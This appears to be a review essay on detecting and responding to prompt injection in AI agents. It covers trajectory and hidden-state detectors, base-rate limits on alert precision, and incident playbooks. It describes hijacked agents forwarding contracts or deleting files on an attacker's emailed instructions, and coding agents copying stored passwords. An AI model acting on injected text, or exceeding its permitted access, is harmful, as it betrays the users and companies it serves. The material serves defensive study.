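Another approach checks whether a sequence of actions fits what the user wanted. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal sequences, each paired with its task. One part of the network turns the task into a list of 128 numbers. The other reads the actions in order, compresses them into another 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the sequence from those.

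Training minimises the sum of two errors:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive error is small when a task's numbers lie close to those of its own sequence and far from those of other tasks' sequences. The reconstruction error is small when the rebuilt sequence matches the original. A new sequence therefore looks abnormal if it belongs with a different task or its steps don't follow the usual patterns.

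To create anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal sequences. For example, it might add a search for new apps to a sequence that handles a customer's request about roaming charges and a phone upgrade. Trajectory Guard found 91% of the altered sequences with a precision of 94%, which implies a false positive rate of about 5%. The inserted steps were plausible mistakes, not attempts to make the agent serve an attacker.

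Advani's detector also flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark. Because the set contained no normal runs, the test could not measure a false positive rate, and a program that flagged every run would have scored 100%.

One of the baselines, a one-class support vector machine, was no more reliable than picking sequences at random. Of the sequences it flagged, 45% had been altered, compared with 46% of all sequences in the test. Advani had described each sequence by averaging the numerical descriptions of its steps. Averaging discards the order of the steps, and one strange step has little effect on the average of many. The same method had added 162 detections in Alshammari and Alsaleh's experiment, so its usefulness depends very much on the numbers a company feeds into it.

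Language models did well as judges. Gemini Flash 1.5 found 98% of the altered sequences at 93% precision, better overall than Trajectory Guard, but took 603 milliseconds per sequence instead of 32. The delay hardly matters for an investigation the next morning, but it matters more if the detector has to approve each plan before the agent acts. Trajectory Guard's F1 score fell from 0.96 for sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more.

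### Learning from labelled attacks

TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard learn from normal runs, so they flag unusual behaviour whatever its cause. A detector trained on attacks can detect injection specifically, but it needs examples to learn from. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 simulated runs of agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, programming and medical records, with a label for each of the 71,024 steps.

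The four labels are benign, injection point, hijacked and failed injection. In the example of the deleted folder, the search that returned the stranger's email would be the injection point and the deletion would be hijacked. If the assistant had read the email and refused, the search would be a failed injection. The collection has 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 resisted attacks, 4,000 ordinary runs and 1,500 harmless runs that resemble attacks, such as an agent handling a genuine security warning.

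*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a detector that the two researchers trained on this collection. For each step, an existing text encoder converts the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the values passed to the tool and the result into 768 numbers. Four more numbers show whether the values include email addresses, and whether any email or web address is outside the user's known contacts and sites. A small neural network then compares each step with every other step in the run. It produces a verdict on the whole run and a label for each step, and is trained to reduce errors in both at once.

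When the detector reads the whole run, it can detect, for example, that the address receiving a file first appeared in a document the agent had just opened.

The baseline was a simple statistical model with six inputs, including the number of steps, the number of outside recipients and a count of suspicious keywords. Both detectors were trained on the same runs and tested on the same 1,722 runs, none of which used a task template that had appeared in training. The table shows the share of each kind of run that each detector flagged.

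| Kind of run | Runs | Baseline | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every later step serves the attacker | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| One or two hijacked steps, then recovery | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| The agent acts on the injection after a delay | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| The agent resists the injection | 218 | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless but resembles an attack | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

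DriftNet found 763 of 775 successful attacks and raised 14 false alarms on the other 947 runs. In 98.7% of the attacked runs, it also identified the step where the injection entered. This would save an analyst a lot of work, since the entry step shows which email to remove and the hijacked steps show which actions to undo.

These are the best results of the three action-based detectors, but they come from an artificial collection in which one model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote every run. The same invented users and companies recur across runs, some mostly in attacks and others mostly in harmless runs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that the user's identity alone was enough to classify 86.9% of the test runs correctly, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common answer. DriftNet reads text that contains these names, so part of its success may come from recognising them.

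DriftNet can't have found the entry step by recognising names, because the names don't reveal where in a run the injection arrived. The step-level results are therefore more convincing than the overall verdicts. They still don't show how DriftNet would perform with real agents, or with runs of several hundred steps, since the longest run in the collection had 11. The researchers also didn't test DriftNet against an attacker who knew about it.

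DriftNet missed 12 successful attacks. In nine of them, the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction, which suggests errors in the generated data. DriftNet gave 11 of the 12 a probability below 0.12, so a slightly lower alert threshold would have caught only one more.

To use DriftNet, a company would need each agent's reasoning, the values it passed to tools and the full results, some of which common logging systems leave out by default. It would also need a current list of contacts. An assistant that writes to new customers every day would weaken the signal from outside addresses, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain haven't measured how well the detector works without that signal.

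### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) look for an unusual pattern in how the hidden state changes from layer to layer.

Their detector first measures the normal changes on a small set of harmless inputs. For a new input, it takes the change δ between two adjacent layers and calculates

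s = ‖(δ − μ)/σ‖

where μ is the average change and σ is its usual spread. A layer gets a high score if its numbers move in a way they rarely do for harmless text. The detector combines the scores from all layers, allowing for the fact that neighbouring layers tend to vary together, and blocks the input if the total is too high. This happens before the model writes a word, and slows the system by less than 0.1%.

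Min and colleagues tested a detector against injections in an email assistant and in a tool that answers programming questions, using four small open models. The detector caught every injection written as ordinary text in all eight combinations of application and model. It also caught every injection written as computer code in the email assistant, but between 43% and 100% of them in the programming tool, depending on the model. They set the threshold to block about 10% of harmless inputs, but in a separate test on models with planted backdoors, the detector blocked between 12.5% and 15.7%. That rate would irritate people who use an assistant all day.

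Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic could build this detector into its service, and a company could run it alongside an open model on its own servers or laptops. A company that uses a provider's model over the internet receives only text, so its security team would have to rely on whatever alerts the provider passed on.

Internal signals can also show that a model has been exposed to an injection without showing that it followed the injected instructions. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) examines this distinction using probes, simple classifiers trained to detect exposure from an agent's hidden states. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain's summary, the probes scored above 0.90 on eight models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also cite a warning that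 near-perfect scores can come from incidental differences between the clean and injected texts. Their own data has the same kind of problem with names.

Alerts that an assistant has been exposed to a prompt injection would be a nuisance if analysts had to look for damage every time the assistant resisted an injection in an email. The alerts could still be useful as reports of attempted attacks.

### Checking the 2026 review

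In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers published from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 47 were mainly about attacks and 12 were mainly about defences. About 66% of the papers concerned what enters an agent, such as injected text, and 4.7% concerned its actions. They concluded in August that none directly addressed detecting anomalies during execution, though one came close by monitoring tool use.

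TraceAegis seems to contradict this, because it appeared in October 2025 and focuses almost entirely on that task. Hossain and colleagues warn that their search may have missed recent papers, and TraceAegis may be one of them. It could also be the paper they describe as coming close, if they counted only work that both observes an agent's tool calls and enforces limits on its privileges.

The other detectors date from 2026, after the period the review covers. Trajectory Guard and DriftNet both analyze sequences of actions, so the claim that nobody works on this problem is no longer true. Alshammari and Alsaleh's system and Min and colleagues' detector are weaker evidence against that claim, because the first uses a support vector machine that does not use tool calls and the second gives its result before the agent acts.

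Hossain and colleagues found that runtime monitoring lacked empirical validation and that few studies let attackers adapt to a detector. That criticism still largely applies. Trajectory Guard and DriftNet have produced results only on prepared data, and TraceAegis's trial on a working agent relied on planted anomalies. None of these experiments used weeks or months of ordinary activity from a company's service account, which a security team would need to learn how often the detector raises false alarms.

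## What happens when detectors meet everyday traffic

A busy AI assistant may handle thousands of harmless requests for every attack, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Laboratory tests hide this problem because attacks usually make up at least about half of their events.

### Why most alerts would be false

Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, depends on three other numbers:

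precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a company's AI applications handle 100,000 interactions a day and 100 of them are attacks, a prevalence of 0.1%. On its attack-heavy test set, Alshammari and Alsaleh's full detector had a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 11%. At those rates, it would catch 81 of the 100 attacks and flag 10,989 of the 99,900 harmless interactions. Only 81 of its 11,070 alerts would be real, a precision of about 0.7%. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 350 full-time analysts.

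Better recall would barely help, since even a detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of 0.9%. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% (81 divided by 99,900). Alshammari and Alsaleh expect tuning to lower their rate to 5–7% within 30 days, but even 5% would mean about 5,000 false alerts a day.

The figure of 100 attacks is an assumption, because no one knows how common injections are in companies' private traffic. If injections were as rare there as on the public web, at roughly one in 100,000, only about one alert in 13,600 would be real.

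*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that watches networks for intruders. The fallacy is to judge a test by its accuracy and ignore how rare its target is. If a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produced 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. The anomaly detectors whose published results Axelsson examined had false alarm rates far above the required level, though some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to it.

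Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Burglars have long exploited this loss of trust, and Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that the best time to get past an alarm is during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

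Because attacks are rare, a missing alert also looks more informative than it is. In the example above, the detector would leave 88,930 interactions unflagged, and all but 19 would be harmless. A company that treated unflagged interactions as harmless would therefore be right 99.98% of the time, but without a detector it could assume every interaction was harmless and still be right 99.9% of the time.

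### Raising precision

A company can require two detectors to agree before it raises an alert, or watch only the actions that could do serious harm. The table shows both approaches applied to the same 100,000 interactions, assuming that 2,000 of them involve a high-risk action, such as sending a file outside the company, and that these include 60 of the 100 attacks. Each detector has the same recall and false positive rate as before, and their errors are independent.

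| What raises an alert | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all interactions | 81 | 10,989 | 0.7% |
| Two detectors agree, all interactions | 66 | 1,209 | 5% |
| One detector, high-risk actions only | 49 | 213 | 19% |
| Two detectors agree, high-risk actions only | 39 | 23 | 63% |

The last arrangement would produce about 62 alerts a day, which two analysts could review. It would miss 61 of the 100 attacks. Most of the missed attacks would involve no high-risk action, but some might still do harm, for example by slanting a summary.

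Independence is hard to achieve, because an unusually long request that triggers one detector may well trigger the other. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, requiring both to fire would leave about 5,500 false alerts a day instead of 1,209. Alshammari and Alsaleh reserve their highest alert level for when a rule and the statistical model both fire, but both use text length, refusals and suspicious keywords from the same gateway. The 162 attacks that only the statistical model caught would never reach that level. Checking the recipient's address against a contact list would probably be more independent, because it doesn't use the text.

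A detector's false positive rate also depends on the unit being counted, a difficulty that Axelsson left for future work. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls per task and a detector judges each call separately. If the errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.08% per call would cause a false alarm in about 1.6% of harmless tasks. A buyer comparing two detectors therefore needs to know whether each rate is per call, per conversation or per task.

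### Alerts from AI tools in 2026

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), a post from the security company Intezer, reports that of roughly 16.9 million alerts in security operations centres, about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Most of these came from ordinary use, such as developers running coding agents.

The post reports that these alerts rose by 685% between February and June, to nearly eight times their earlier level. It also mentions an 18-fold rise in six months without explaining the difference. It applies the 685% to the AI share of alerts in one passage and to the number of these alerts in another. Intezer gained customers during the period, which could explain part of a rise in the number.

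| Intezer's category | Share of AI-related alerts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | A genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app set off a ransomware warning |
| Security risk | 5.8% | A coding agent copied every password stored on a Mac into a file in order to read one |
| Real attack | 0.02% | A phishing email used the name of a well-known AI company |

The 0.02% comes to about 15 alerts. Fishbein identifies none of them as a prompt injection and says no confirmed attack came through a company's own agent. The post mentions injection only as a possible risk when employees connect AI services to company accounts.

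This is weak evidence that injections are rare. Many of the alerts came from software that watches employees' computers, while a hijacked email assistant may run on a supplier's servers and only send a permitted message. Even when an alert appears, its cause may be unclear. In one case, the code editor Cursor used a technique that intruders use to steal passwords from a computer's memory. Fishbein thinks Cursor probably did this to fix a programming problem, but advises analysts to ask why an agent ran such a tool and whether someone had exploited the agent.

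Fishbein mentions "numerous enterprise environments" but doesn't give the number of customers, and they may not resemble companies in general. Intezer also has a commercial interest in reporting many false alarms, because they give companies a good reason to buy the automated alert triage it sells. A May article in The Hacker News (2026) promotes the product by reporting that it passed fewer than 2% of alerts to a human analyst.

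The product automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts and sent 5.4% to an analyst. It classified only 79.8% as benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9%, or about 1,400 alerts, without classifying them as benign. Those alerts may all have been noise, but a company that closes alerts automatically should have someone check a sample.

Much of the noise came from detection rules that predate AI agents. At one customer, a single rule produced 55% of the alerts that Intezer's system rated critical. A developer's agent had triggered the rule while setting up its working environment. Fishbein recommends correcting such rules before adding new ones.

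### When normal keeps changing

A baseline is useful only if future work resembles past work. An employee may ask a general assistant to summarise mail on Monday and to cancel forty meetings on Tuesday. The cancellations look nothing like the assistant's earlier activity, but the employee wanted them. The assistant may also do the same task differently on different days.

The software changes as well. Alshammari and Alsaleh warn that models differ in how often they refuse, how long they take and how varied their answers are, so a company has to recalibrate the detector for each model, prompt template and field of work. If a supplier released a more cautious model, the researchers' rule on refusal rates could immediately fire across the whole company. A new tool would also create sequences of calls the detector had never recorded.

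Updating the baseline slowly gives the company weeks of false alerts after every change, but updating it quickly may cause the detector to treat an attack in progress as normal. Axelsson lists this as a known weakness of anomaly detection, since an attacker can introduce unusual behaviour gradually until the system stops flagging it.

Recording the version of each component helps an analyst see whether a jump in refusals began with an update. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends logging the model's name and version and keeping a history of the developer's instructions. The company can also use these records to keep a separate baseline for each version, although a new baseline starts with no history.

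Alshammari and Alsaleh suggest running a new detector in "shadow mode" at first, recording alerts without interrupting anyone, so that a company can measure the false positive rate on its own traffic. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.08%, the company would need about 3,700 harmless interactions in a row without a false alert. A busy company could collect that many in an hour, but traffic from that hour wouldn't include end-of-quarter reports or reflect next month's model update. The company also can't be certain that all the traffic was harmless.

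Agents that use an employee's login also make it harder to establish a baseline of that employee's normal activity. Fishbein points out that suspicious activity the user didn't know about used to suggest that an intruder had taken over the machine, but now an agent may be responsible. The post recommends running agents in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, to limit what they can reach and make their actions easier to distinguish from the user's.

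A service account with one narrow job is much easier to model. Regan (2026), writing for Darktrace, which sells behavioural detection, gives a hypothetical example in *Microsoft Perception, Agentic Insiders and the Role of Behavioral Security*. An agent that normally reads customer records in Salesforce during US business hours suddenly starts listing files in SharePoint and opening unusual outside connections. The agent may have permission for every step, but the change is obvious because its usual work is so limited.

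The same would be true of an account that reads invoices from one mailbox and enters them in one accounting system. It has few tools and few destinations, and its owner can tell the security team before anything changes. A baseline of its actions would still miss an injection that changed the bank account number on an invoice, because the agent would make its usual calls in the usual order.

If engineers can list everything such an account should do, they can often block everything else, so the company could also drop much of the baseline. A general assistant needs a baseline because nobody can write that list for it, and the baseline is unreliable for the same reason.

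### Following one alert

Suppose an email assistant's service account triggers an alert by sending a contract to an address it has never used before. An analyst opens the conversation and finds that the employee asked only for a summary of the morning's mail. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, very few organisations have a written plan for this kind of incident. It says ordinary plans assume predictable software, flaws that a patch can fix, and evidence in familiar places such as system logs.

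The analyst pauses the assistant so it can't act on any more messages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also recommends blocking outbound traffic and freezing queues. A second email with another contract might already be waiting to go out.

Pausing the assistant doesn't cancel its login. If the attacker has copied its access token, the copy will work from another computer until the company revokes the token. The analyst therefore revokes the assistant's credentials and tests that the old ones fail. That test would have exposed Cline's mistake when it deleted the wrong token. Revocation may be unnecessary if the attacker never had the token, but the analyst can't know that in the first few minutes.

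Next, the analyst copies the evidence: the employee's request, the developer's instructions, the retrieved emails, the model's raw output, the tool calls and anything in the assistant's memory. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends preserving the raw output because the model may not produce it again from the same input. It also tells responders to make forensic copies before containing an application with memory, because the containment measures include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which would destroy evidence.

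To find the source text, the analyst checks the emails that entered the prompt before the model generated the request to send the contract. One, from a stranger, contains a request to forward the contract. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises blocking the malicious source and preventing the application from retrieving it again.

The analyst then searches the logs for every other session in which the assistant retrieved that email. If 40 employees received it and six had asked for a summary that morning, the analyst has six sessions to check for actions the assistant took afterward and 34 more mailboxes to clean. Copies may have different identifiers in different mailboxes, so the search should also cover the sender and the wording. If the assistant saved part of the email to a shared memory, sessions in which it never opened the email may also need checking.

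The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes a sample playbook for prompt injection, but it would not be enough here. When the injection arrives in retrieved web content, the playbook's steps are to filter the content, alert the security operations centre and record the incident. They don't include pausing the agent or checking what it has already done. This may be adequate if the detector catches the text before the model acts. Once a contract has left the company, responders also need to follow the framework's general advice for agents, which is to disable the agent's tools.

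The company may never recover the contract. *SoK* recommends that before it brings the assistant back, the company close the route the attacker used and turn the incident into a test to run after later changes. It might first restore only the assistant's ability to read mail, and require approval for outgoing messages until it has some confidence in the repair.

### Stopping an agent automatically

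An agent can send a contract seconds after reading an email, long before an analyst opens the alert. *AIR* (2026) therefore proposes building detection, containment and recovery into the agent's cycle of steps. Software that intervenes this quickly can prevent harm, but it will also act on false alerts.

With the detector from the first calculation, automatic containment would interrupt about 136 harmless interactions for every attack it caught. If each interruption cost £5 in lost time, stopping an attack would have to save more than about £680 on average to be worthwhile. With two independent detectors monitoring only high-risk actions, that threshold would fall to about £3 because precision would be higher.

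The cost also depends on how much the company stops.

| Response | What it stops | Cost of a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one tool call for approval | One message, deletion or payment | One employee waits |
| Switch to read-only tools | All messages and changes by the agent | Users can still get summaries |
| Pause the agent | All of its work | Every user loses the assistant |
| Revoke the service account's credentials | Everything that uses that login | Other programs may fail, and engineers must issue new credentials |

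In *When Guardrails Break*, Carignan (2026) presents Darktrace's case for the narrowest response that will work, such as blocking one unusual connection or limiting one tool call, but concedes that a badly chosen response can do more damage than the incident itself. Pausing a payroll agent on payday because of a new bank account number might delay everyone's wages, when the company could have held only the payment to that account.

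Holding a call works only if the software checks the call before running it. A system that detects the message from a log a minute later can stop the next contract from going out, but not the first. Broad automatic responses also let outsiders cause disruption. If any suspicious email pauses the assistant, an outsider can keep it paused by sending more of them. Holding individual outgoing messages would leave the assistant available for other work.

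### How much to rely on detection

Darktrace and the NCSC disagree about how much companies should rely on detection. Carignan calls least privilege and secure design foundational but argues that fixed controls can't fully secure software that behaves unpredictably. An agent may combine several permitted actions into a harmful result that nobody foresaw. Carignan therefore thinks companies need behavioural detection and automatic containment now, rather than after their governance programmes mature.

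In a post for the NCSC, David C puts design first, recommending safeguards outside the language model that limit what the system can do, and lists monitoring last. David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Each accepts part of the other's position, but they differ on what a company should depend on when an injection succeeds. The NCSC's approach has a clear advantage if the company can say in advance which actions an application must never take, because a limit on those actions works however rare attacks are and however well the attacker has disguised the email. Such limits also leave a detector fewer risky actions to watch, which raises precision.

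Limits built into an application's design also interrupt legitimate work. A rule that allows files to be sent only to known contacts will block the first contract sent to every new customer. But the employee can see why the file was blocked and ask for an exception, while an alert about an "unusual" action may be hard for anyone to explain.

Darktrace's argument is stronger for a general assistant whose proper actions nobody can list, or for a purchased product whose design the customer can't change. Regan adds that behavioural monitoring can check whether the fixed controls are working. For example, it could alert a company that its assistant had sent a file when the controls should have prevented it.

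Neither Darktrace post gives a recall or a false positive rate for hijacked agents. Regan says Darktrace's system can reduce a large enterprise's billions of signals to as few as 20 cases that merit human attention. That is a manageable workload, but readers can't tell from that figure how many of the cases are real attacks or how many attacks the system discarded. Darktrace also sells the detection and containment that it calls necessary. The NCSC has no product to sell, but David C's post includes no trial comparing the two approaches.
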